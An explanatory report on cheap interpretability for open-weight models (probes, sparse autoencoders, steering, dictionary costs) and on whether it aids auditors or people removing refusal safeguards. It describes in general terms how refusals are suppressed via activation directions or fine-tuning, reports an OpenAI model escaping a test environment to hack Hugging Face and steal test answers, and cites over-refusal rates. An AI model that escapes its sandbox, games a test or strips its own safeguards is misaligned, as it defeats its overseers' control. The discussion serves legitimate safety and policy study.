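# Cheap interpretability on open-weight AI models as a means of auditing them and of removing their safeguards

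## What open weights let outsiders read and change

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models. In a language model, the weights are billions of numbers that determine how the model predicts what comes next in a text. Interpretability, the study of what a model computes on its way to an answer, needs access to those numbers, and since 2024 several developers have published free tools for it. Independent auditors can use these tools to search a model for faults that its developer missed, while people who want it to answer harmful requests can use them to find and disable whatever makes it refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, because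 released weights spread irreversibly and their safeguards are "relatively easy to remove".

### What comes with the download

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to AI models. They range from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to full releases that include the weights, training code and training data. Open-weight models fall between programming interfaces and full releases. Their developers publish the weights but usually keep the data and training code private, so the term "open source" usually doesn't fit them.

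A closed service takes in text and returns text. In between, it may add hidden instructions before the user's message, filter the input or output, search the web, or use other models (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*). If the service declines a request, a tester can't tell whether the model declined or a filter stepped in. The model may also change between tests. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores at identifying prime numbers varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions, and neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model whose provider shares its internal states.

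A downloaded model is a fixed file that stays the same until the user changes it, and it runs without the provider's hidden instructions. Any filter the developer supplies is a separate program that the user can choose not to run, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable. While the model runs, the user can copy its intermediate numbers and overwrite them before the computation continues. The user can also change the weights themselves, most often by fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Some closed providers also offer fine-tuning, but they control access to the weights and can monitor what customers do.

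Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its internals. Tampering is any change to weights or activations that weakens a model's safeguards or adds harmful abilities. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much tampering it withstands while the model stays useful.

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not do this for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

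### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so it produces about 147,000 activations per token. This count includes only the residual stream, the main channel from layer to layer.

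The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, so researchers learn more from directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers that tracks one concept or behaviour, such as "this text is in Chinese". Researchers measure how strongly the pattern is present by multiplying each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the pattern and adding up the products. A large sum means that the pattern is present. That models store concepts this way is still a hypothesis. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) cites several lines of evidence that it holds for a significant fraction of activations, but the rest may work differently.

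A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Given an activation x, it computes w·x + b, where w is a direction and b an offset, and converts the result into a probability that the property is present. Training sets w and b so that these probabilities match the labels on a collection of examples. Probes are simple and quick, but someone must first decide which property to look for. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not whether the model acts on it.

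### The sparse autoencoder

A feature dictionary lets people study a model without knowing in advance what to look for. It is a large set of learned directions, only a few of which are used to describe each activation. The dictionary is usually made by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network, on the model's activations without labels. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI described the version below in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses it with small additions.

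Let x be an activation. The encoder, a table of numbers E, subtracts a baseline b and gives every entry in the dictionary a score:

s = E(x − b)

The TopK rule keeps the k largest scores and sets all the others to zero:

z = TopK(s)

The decoder, a second table D, adds up the directions that survived, each weighted by its score, and puts the baseline back:

x̂ = Dz + b

The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of x that the dictionary fails to capture. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the squared error, summed over all entries of the list.

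Each column of D is one direction. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the autoencoder as selecting k vectors out of n and rebuilding the input from their sum, with each vector weighted by its score. k must be small, because if it were close to n, reconstruction would be trivial and the directions would not need to mean anything. Instead of limiting k, older designs penalized the total size of the scores, which had the side effect of shrinking every score towards zero.

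In a toy example, the activation is x = (5, 4, 2), the baseline is b = (1, 1, 1), and the dictionary has four directions, with k = 2. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. Subtracting the baseline from the activation leaves (4, 3, 1).

| Entry | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
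| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.6 | 0 |

The decoder computes 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 1) = (5, 4, 1). The reconstruction error is (0, 0, 1), with a squared size of 1. Two entries now describe the activation almost completely.

Real dictionaries are far bigger. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries for seven Qwen models. For Qwen3-8B, each layer has its own dictionary of about 65,000 directions, or sixteen for every number in the activation. Only 50 or 100 of these directions are active at a time.

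The leftover error matters more than it looks. Gao and colleagues built a dictionary with 16 million entries for GPT-4, then ran the model with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the true activation. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more lenient measure, which compares the damage with what happens when the activation is set to zero. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful for judging claims to have read a model's thoughts.

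People or other models assign meanings to the autoencoder's entries afterwards, by collecting texts on which an entry is active and guessing what the texts share. The guesses can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe an entry that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" gets a high score in automatic grading, although it also covers many texts on which the entry is inactive. Lieberum and colleagues call the entries "latents" to distinguish what the autoencoder learned from the concepts that the model supposedly uses.

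### One direction for reading and for changing

A column of D is a list of numbers with the same length as the activation. Outsiders can therefore use the same column to read the model, by comparing it with an activation, or to change the model, by adding it to one.

*Qwen-Scope* describes a harmless case in which a Qwen3 model, prompted in English, began to mix Chinese into its answer. The team ranked the dictionary entries by how active they were on the faulty answer and found a Chinese-language entry, number 6159, near the top. When they suppressed that entry during generation, the Chinese disappeared and the English answer remained.

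The technique is steering, which means adding or suppressing a direction while the model runs, to change what it does. The formula is

h′ = h + αd

where h is the activation at some layer, d is the direction and α sets the strength. A positive α amplifies the concept and a negative α suppresses it. The model carries on from h′, and its weights stay as they were. In the Qwen case d was the Chinese-language direction and α was negative. In a second demonstration the team took a direction for classical Chinese with a positive α, and a story in modern Chinese continued in a literary style.

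Suppose entry 1 in the toy case stands for Chinese. Steering with α = −4 changes the activation from (5, 4, 2) to (1, 4, 2) and lowers the score of entry 1 from 4 to 0. Because steering edits the original activation, not the reconstruction, it keeps the part that the dictionary failed to capture. But entry 4 overlaps with entry 1, so its score rises from −1.6 to 0.8. Any dictionary with more directions than the activation has numbers must contain such overlaps, so an edit aimed at one concept can disturb others.

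A single repaired answer would be weak evidence that the entry caused the fault, so the team looked at unwanted language switching across five models. The score of the Chinese entry rose over the tokens before the first Chinese one and peaked at the switch. Subtracting the entry's direction at the token just before the switch made switching rarer, and subtracting more of it had a larger effect. Subtracting the direction of an unrelated language did almost nothing. This control is convincing because it rules out the possibility that any change at that token would have reduced switching.

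Steering lasts only as long as someone applies it. The team also wrote the change into the weights, by fine-tuning with an extra penalty whenever dictionary entries for the unwanted language became too active. In Qwen3-1.7B, the share of answers that slipped into Chinese fell from 0.81% with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.22% with the penalty. The effect was smaller in Qwen3-8B, where the share fell from 0.96% to 0.66%. Every copy of the modified weights includes the change, and people can run it without the dictionary.

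The team decided against this treatment for another fault, endless repetition in answers. The entries they had found for it were also active when a model repeated a question at the user's request, so suppressing them might have damaged that ability. Anyone who looks for the entry behind a behaviour, for good or bad purposes, faces the same problem.

### How models learn to refuse

Developers add refusal deliberately and late in training, whereas nobody intended the stray Chinese. During pretraining, a model first learns to predict text from trillions of tokens. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that it acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to people.

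The most direct way to train a model to refuse harmful requests is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair each request with a written refusal and train the model to reproduce the refusals. Preference training shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same request and shifts it towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards or penalises them. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared plain supervised training, supervised training on written-out safety reasoning, and preference training in three open-weight models. They found that the training method changes how the model computes a refusal.

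Safety data is a small part of what these models are trained on. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a model whose makers publish the training data as well as the weights. In the smaller version of its reasoning model, safety prompts make up 89,642 of the 2,268,468 prompts in supervised fine-tuning (about 4%) and 11,881 of the 200,000 in preference training (about 6%). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean open-weight model with 688 billion parameters, for which safety data makes up about 0.9% of the fine-tuning samples. That model's reinforcement learning stage rewards answers that are safe and informative, so a bare refusal does not automatically earn the best score.

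That reward addresses a real problem, because refusal training also makes models refuse some harmless requests. Developers limit this by mixing in ordinary questions with helpful answers, but the result is sensitive to the proportions. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) gives an example from a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. Its developers added many more refusal examples without changing the amount of general data, so the general share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and wrongful refusals nearly doubled.

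An experiment in *Qwen-Scope* gives a sense of how much refusal training changes a model. Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 50,000 general instructions had an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that it answered, of 73%. Adding 8,000 safety examples to the training data lowered the rate to 22%. The main drawback was that refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.5% to 34.5%. The score on a test of school mathematics also fell by about five points. On MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, the two models scored 76.6 and 76.3.

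### Lacking knowledge and declining to use it

The two models in that experiment had learned practically the same things, but one refused many more requests. MMLU doesn't specifically test dangerous knowledge, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the order of training, in which models first acquire knowledge and then learn from a comparatively small set of examples when to withhold it. Casper and colleagues add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

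A model may fail to answer a question because it lacks the information or because it has the information and refuses to give it, and the two cases look alike from outside. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests both cases with 213 sets of four questions. In each set, one question asks for information that no model could have, such as the phone number of a person who does not exist. Another asks for something comparable that is real and sensitive. The other two are near-copies of these that a model should answer. All six models in the study refused the first two and answered the others.

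Inside the models, safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge are related but distinct. Each has its own direction, and the cosine similarity between the two, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, peaked between 0.70 and 0.79 depending on the model. A probe trained on safety refusals also recognised refusals for lack of knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained the other way round managed only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The more specific signals appear mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the model commits to refusing before it specifies the grounds. With a suitable probe, activations can therefore help an auditor distinguish two refusals that read much the same.

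Refusal removal means altering a model so that it no longer declines harmful requests. One form, called abliteration, works on directions in the model's activations. Refusal removal may bring out an answer that the model knows but declines to give. A model that never learned the answer can at most invent one, as it might invent a phone number for somebody who does not exist. To get more, the person tampering would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

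## The main positions and where they part

Releasing a model's weights helps both auditors and people who want the model to stop refusing, and observers disagree about which group gains more. This became a public dispute in July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed an open letter defending open weights, and Anthropic, which keeps its own models' weights private, published a reply.

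Most participants argue about open weights as a whole. The effect of cheap interpretability is a narrower question, because a developer can release weights that nobody has good tools to interpret, and people can remove refusals by fine-tuning without interpreting the model. The four main positions are that it mainly helps oversight, that it mainly helps misuse, that it changes little, and that its effect depends on how the developer made the model safe.

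### Inspection as a check on developers

Supporters of open weights as a means of oversight argue that a developer's assurances about its own product are weak evidence. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from Ai2, the nonprofit institute that makes the Olmo models, argues that trust should rest on evidence that independent researchers can examine. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories include Google, Meta, OpenAI and the interpretability company Goodfire, says that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". With the weights, an outsider can look for such faults without anyone's permission, and a second team can repeat the check on an identical file. The signatories compare this with open-source software, which many people can examine and improve.

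The argument also depends on inspection being cheap. An auditor who has the weights but can't afford to build a feature dictionary may learn little from them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) removes much of that cost for one family of models, Gemma 3. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data to build tools for every layer of these models, and it gives the tools away in the hope that others will use them to audit and debug AI systems. If all these premises hold, more people look for faults and find more of them, and anyone can check the findings.

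Research on refusals is one of the best examples of how open weights help safety research. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, which releases the open-weight Inkling models, people understand how shallow refusal safeguards are only because researchers could study open weights directly. The same research also supports the other side, because explaining how a safeguard fails helps people who want to defeat it.

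Some audits require more than a model's weights. Ai2 points out that researchers also need training data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Without the data, for example, they can't easily tell whether a model solved a test question or had already seen a paraphrase of it.

A bigger weakness is the step from finding a fault to fixing it. When someone finds a security hole in open-source software, the maintainers release a fix and most users install it. A model's developer can also release a fixed version, but people who want the fault will keep the old one. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with their points about access and competition but disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

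Much of the benefit may also be available without a public release. Thinking Machines proposes giving vetted safety researchers access to a model's internals at an earlier stage. They could use the same techniques, but the developer would choose them and could end their access. The oversight argument for public release therefore depends heavily on how much it matters that auditors can work without permission.

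### Misuse that nobody can recall

The opposing argument has four premises. Some models can help people do serious harm. Removing their refusals takes little money or effort. A developer's other controls, such as monitoring users and closing accounts, don't work on a copy that someone runs privately. Release is permanent. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open-weight models come with "no undo button" and that people can change their behaviour "with minimal cost and effort". They don't expect licences to help much, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibit.

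Government testers accept most of these premises. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well the Chinese model GLM-5.2 resists hostile prompts, and added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust.

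The argument so far concerns weights, and interpretability matters to it if it makes removing safeguards easier or lets more people do it. According to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, removal used to take time and deep expertise but became far more accessible in 2026. Tools meant for defence may contribute. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a method that strengthens refusals using directions in a model's activations, and acknowledges that the same directions could weaken them. It recommends treating the directions as controlled material and disclosing them in stages. On this view, attackers could also use a public library of directions meant for auditors.

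Attackers may also benefit sooner. An audit prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result, which can take years, while a person with an altered model can act alone. Amodei worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but a defence such as a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. In computer security, Saxe predicts an underground market in access to open-weight models, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords (*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*).

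People can hold these views without supporting a ban on open-weight models. Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated one, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as the evidence of its safety justifies.

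The premise about serious harm is the least settled. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argued that waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake. Their argument supports caution but doesn't show how much danger cheap refusal removal adds. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* accepts that closed access measurably lowers risk but rejects it as the primary protection against catastrophe, arguing that many actors share responsibility for managing risk.

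Commercial interests complicate the disagreement. Many signatories of the open letter sell hosting or build products on open models, and Amodei was answering accusations that Anthropic wanted to protect its business. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi thinks that interests largely drive the debate, but also gives arguments for openness that don't depend on either side's revenue, including privacy and a wider variety of models.

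### Why it may change little

The premises of the third argument come mostly from people who don't draw its conclusion. One premise is that refusals were never much of an obstacle. AISI got past the occasional refusals of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro just by trying again. Another is that fine-tuning already removes refusals from open-weight models, as Casper and colleagues describe. A method that works on directions would then give people another way to do something they could already do.

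The remaining premise is about marginal risk, the harm that a release or technique adds beyond what people could already do. Thinking Machines trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, and judged that these versions added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI reached a similar judgement about gpt-oss. If a comparable model is already available without refusals, removing refusals from one more model adds little risk.

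A similar argument applies to auditors. If patient questioning brings out most of a model's faults, examining its internals will mostly confirm what testers already know. But this argument could be wrong even if the one about refusals is right, and people who expect cheap interpretability to change little need both to be right. If attackers gain nothing from interpretability because they already have fine-tuning, but auditors gain something because questioning misses hidden faults, cheap interpretability would favour oversight.

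Justifying a release by pointing to existing models has a problem that Transformer calls a moving target. Each developer compares its new model with those already released, so many small increases in danger can each pass the comparison while the total danger grows. Thinking Machines agrees that not advancing the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient" for release, and also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

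Ease of use matters for refusal removal too. Two methods may produce equally compliant models, but more people will use the one that needs less skill. The argument that little has changed is more convincing for skilled attackers, who had other options, than for people who would have given up.

### Missing knowledge instead of refusals

A fourth group of researchers thinks it is a mistake to assume, as the three arguments so far mostly do, that refusals are what keeps a user from getting a harmful answer. As Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes, neither refusal training nor filters change the knowledge stored in the model. If a developer leaves the dangerous material out, an attacker has to supply it, which should take much more work than suppressing a refusal.

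Stephen Casper, a co-author of the main study of this approach, put the claim strongly in a University of Oxford announcement (2025), saying that a model without the unwanted knowledge "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. Thinking Machines gives a reason to expect this in biology, where much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model learns from particular documents. A developer may therefore be able to leave those documents out without harming ordinary use.

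Developers have two main ways to do this. They can filter the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the study Casper was describing. Or they can confine sensitive knowledge to removable parts of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tried this in experimental models. A developer could then delete a part from the weights it releases but keep it for a vetted laboratory. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied the method to its production models.

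People who favour leaving knowledge out are fairly open about where it may fail:

- A model may use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt or through a search tool, as *Deep Ignorance* reports.
- A capable model may work out some of the missing material by general reasoning, a possibility that Thinking Machines raises.
- Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with useful knowledge to separate. Casper and colleagues give the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.
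- Filtering may not help with behaviour. Casper and colleagues find it promising for whole scientific fields, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests.

Casper and colleagues also write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The argument for leaving knowledge out of a model is therefore that this safeguard takes more fine-tuning and data to undo than others do, and a large enough difference would still matter.

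This argument is compatible with parts of the others. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) says it is hard to overstate how much open weights benefit safety research, but also warns that they can spread permanently and that people can undo their safeguards. If leaving knowledge out of a model works, developers could release weights for inspection with less fear of what happens when someone removes the model's refusals.

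### Legitimate reasons to want a model that does not refuse

Some people have good reasons to want a model without refusals. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, to steal the answers to its test. Hugging Face then needed to analyse records full of real attack commands. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

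Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, concluded that the safeguards had "impaired defensive security". The software developer Simon Willison saw the incident as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software. But Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in the form its developer, Z.ai, had published, so the incident is good evidence that defenders need permissive models and weaker evidence that they need to remove refusals themselves.

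The need is more regular in authorised security testing, where a company pays testers to attack its own systems and a model that refuses to help is of limited use. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists such testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models, along with analysing sensitive data.

Closed providers can meet some of the demand. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Anthropic offered Mythos, a version of its Claude Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations. This keeps the permissive model away from most attackers but also excludes defenders the provider hasn't approved. Saxe had complained earlier that defenders were losing access to the most advanced closed model just as attackers gained a nearly equal open one.

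Evaluators also have a reason to remove safeguards, because they learn little from a refusal about what a model could do. A developer who wants to know the worst case has to test a version that complies. Thinking Machines and OpenAI both did this before releasing weights, and Thinking Machines compares it to crash-testing cars. Casper argues that any realistic assessment of an open-weight model must include tampering, and that testers therefore need its parameters.

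These purposes are a clearer justification for making a compliant model than for publishing one. An evaluator can delete the altered copy after the test, and a security company can keep its copy private. Once someone publishes an altered model, its legitimate users cannot control who else uses it.

### The five disputed questions

Much of the disagreement is about questions that researchers can test. The first is how much money, skill and time it takes to inspect a model compared with removing its refusals. The argument for oversight is stronger if a small independent group can carry out a useful audit. If removing refusals takes far fewer resources than any useful audit, that strengthens the argument about misuse. Interpretability has changed little if editing directions in a model's activations takes an attacker about as many resources as fine-tuning. For those who would leave dangerous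 knowledge out of models, the important comparison is between removing a refusal and teaching the model what it never learned.

Another open question is what inspection finds that questioning misses. Researchers can test this by training a hidden trait, called an implanted behaviour, into a model and comparing how well two teams find it. One team gets the model's internals and the other only its answers, with the same time and budget. A clear win for the first team would support the case for oversight, particularly if auditors also found unknown faults in models that people use. A tie would suggest that inspection adds little. If inspection located refusals well but was poor at finding anything else, it would mainly help misuse. If it could reliably distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge, developers who leave material out of training could use it to check their work.

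Researchers also disagree about why refusals fail. Refusals may fail because current training methods are poor. If so, outsiders who expose the weakness help developers fix it, as the case for oversight predicts. If any refusal is easy to suppress while the underlying knowledge remains in the model, publishing better tools mainly helps attackers, and leaving that knowledge out looks more attractive. If prompting, fine-tuning and manipulating the model's internal directions all exploit the same weakness, interpretability explains why refusals fail but doesn't make them much easier to bypass.

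The fourth question is whether any defence lasts when a determined attacker has the weights. If refusals kept working after serious tampering, the misuse argument would lose a central premise and releasing models for inspection would be safer. If attackers can quickly remove trained refusals but can't restore missing knowledge, the choice of safeguard matters most. If both safeguards fail, the case that release mainly helps misuse becomes much stronger. A defence that blocks attacks using the model's internal directions but not fine-tuning would fit the view that little has changed, since attackers would switch methods.

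Finally, the positions differ on how much harm follows. The relevant test compares people who have an altered model with similar people who have only the tools already available. A large gain on dangerous tasks, or many new people able to attempt them, would favour the misuse argument, while no measurable gain would suggest that little has changed. If only models that had kept the dangerous knowledge produced a gain, that would support leaving the knowledge out. The case for oversight can still hold if audits prevent more harm than the altered models add, but showing this requires evidence that developers or users acted on what the auditors found. The date of the baseline also matters, because almost any release will seem to add little compared with last month's models.

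## What inspection costs and what removal costs

The cost of inspecting a model depends on how much the auditor wants to examine. A probe for one known property costs perhaps a dollar in computing. A feature dictionary for one layer of a small model costs from less than a dollar to a few thousand dollars. Detailed dictionaries for every layer of a model family still require the resources of a large company. Casper and colleagues estimate that removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning costs tens of dollars. Dictionaries have become much cheaper since 2024, but this helps auditors more than attackers because removing refusals doesn't require a dictionary.

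### Free suites of dictionaries

When Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024, most dictionaries for modern models covered a single layer, and many described proprietary models that outsiders couldn't run. The high cost of training a full set limited what researchers outside industry could do. Gemma Scope has more than 400 dictionaries, with over 30 million entries, for three Gemma 2 models. Training them took over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk.

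A dictionary with 131,000 entries took only about 24 hours to train on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips. It trained on 8 billion tokens, in almost 2 million batches of 4,096 tokens that took 45 milliseconds each. The full release took far more compute because it contains over 2,000 dictionaries. For the two smaller models, the team trained dictionaries at three places in every layer, and it repeated the training at several levels of sparsity.

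Activations also take up far more space than text. At one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens produced about 100 tebibytes, or 14 kilobytes for a token of a few letters. The team kept them to retrain dictionaries with different settings. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost no more than a tenth as much as running the model over the text again. Someone who already knows the right settings can generate activations as needed and store very little.

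Google DeepMind followed in December 2025 with Gemma Scope 2, which covers five Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The company stored about five times as much data as for the first suite and trained over a trillion dictionary parameters. It limited the most resource-intensive parts to certain layers and models. Only four layers of each model have a million-entry dictionary. Cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but follow a computation through all the layers, exist only for the two smallest models. According to Google DeepMind's technical paper, the compute that such multi-layer tools need grows with the square of the number of layers unless engineers take special measures. The company saved some training time by adapting the base models' dictionaries to the chat versions instead of starting over.

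The Qwen Team chose to cover many models and layers rather than train larger dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* has two groups of dictionaries for each of seven models, and each group covers every layer. All 544 dictionaries describe only the residual stream, and the largest have about 128,000 entries.

Individuals have begun to publish suites too. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* provides a dictionary for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B. Each dictionary was trained on 110 million tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for Gemma Scope. The developer used only programming text because he or she wanted features for training a helper model that drafts code. The dictionaries may therefore have few useful entries for an auditor studying how Qwen3.8 discusses politics.

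| Suite | Publisher | Models | Places per layer | Entries per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, some layers of 27B | 3 (1 for 27B) | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3: five sizes, 270M to 27B | 3 | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen Team | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 1 | 32,000 to 128,000 |
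| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | An individual | Qwen3.8-27B | 1 | 41,000 |

The publisher of a free suite pays once to train the dictionaries, and each auditor pays only to run the model on texts of their choice and look up the active entries. The full set is a large download, but an auditor can start with a single layer. For Qwen3-8B, one layer's dictionary has about 537 million parameters, and a set for all 36 layers has 19 billion, more than twice as many as the model.

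Google and the Qwen Team publish interpretability tools for their own models, so an auditor who uses these tools depends on the inspected company's choice of which layers to cover and which text to train them on. The Qwen Team used in-house text, so outsiders can't repeat the training exactly, but they can check a dictionary by measuring its reconstruction error on their own texts.

The largest gap is in model size. None of these suites covers a model with more than 35 billion parameters, while the Korean model A.X K2 has 688 billion. Without a published dictionary, auditors must train one themselves or use other methods.

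### A million entries on one GPU

In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire, writing for Goodfire, measured what training a dictionary now takes. The largest had 1,048,576 entries and described one layer of Gemma 2 2B. It trained on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that many cloud companies rent out by the hour. Each step of 4,096 tokens took 0.7831 seconds, with the language model on the same chip. For 500 million tokens, the amount in chanind-goodfire's main experiments, the calculation is:

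steps = 500,000,000 / 4,096 ≈ 122,000

hours = 122,000 × 0.7831 / 3,600 ≈ 26.6

In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the full run would cost about $73 to $94.

The main obstacle to training such a dictionary on one chip is memory. The dictionary has 4.83 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the language model, and the training algorithm, Adam, keeps two running averages for each of them. At the usual 32 bits per number, these averages alone take up 36 gibibytes, and the whole job doesn't fit on the chip. Storing them at 8 bits reduces this to about 9 gibibytes. Recomputing the largest intermediate results in blocks instead of storing them halved the memory in tests on somewhat smaller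 dictionaries, but made each step 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Each of these two changes doubles the number of dictionary entries that fit on the chip.

In Gemma 2 2B, the first token of a sequence produces activations about 14 times larger than usual, and dictionaries that stored numbers in 8 bits reconstructed these activations 23 times worse than full-precision ones did. Scores on a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks showed no effect. Stochastic rounding, which rounds a number up or down at random but favors the nearer value, removed most of this error. It rounds 2.3 to 2 in 70% of cases and to 3 in 30%, so small changes survive on average. The remaining error was about twice that of full precision, and training took 1.6% longer.

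An auditor should therefore not rely on a single benchmark score for an 8-bit dictionary. But the failure affected only unusually large activations. Another kind of token missing from the training data had small activations and didn't cause this failure, so the result doesn't mean that 8-bit dictionaries miss unusual behaviour in general.

The cost of $73 to $94 is a projection. The million-entry dictionary trained for only 200 steps, which was enough to show that the method runs. Chanind-goodfire measured quality only up to 524,288 entries.

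The number of training tokens affects the cost even more. Lieberum and colleagues trained their million-entry dictionaries on 16 billion tokens. At chanind-goodfire's speed, that would take about 850 hours and cost $2,300 to $3,000. It's not clear that an auditor needs so many tokens. In chanind-goodfire's tests, the benchmark score barely changed between 114 million and 909 million tokens, or between 32,768 and 524,288 dictionary entries. But the whole range of scores was smaller than the smallest difference the benchmark could reliably detect, so these tests don't settle the question.

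Smaller experiments cost less. Training six dictionaries of 16,000 entries each on 200 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B costs about a dollar, including the cost of running the model. That is enough to test a new training method, but not to cover a whole model. The cost of the programming suite for Qwen3.8-27B falls in between. If training time is proportional to the number of parameters, chanind-goodfire's speeds imply a cost of roughly $60 to $115 for all 64 dictionaries, plus the cost of running the language model.

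Storage needs are falling too. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found that a dictionary's quality depends mainly on how many different activations it is trained on. After a certain point, reusing activations works about as well as generating new ones. In their experiments with Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, reuse cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with negligible loss. If the same held for Gemma 2 9B, the 100 tebibytes needed for one place in one layer would shrink to between 1.6 and 12.5 tebibytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

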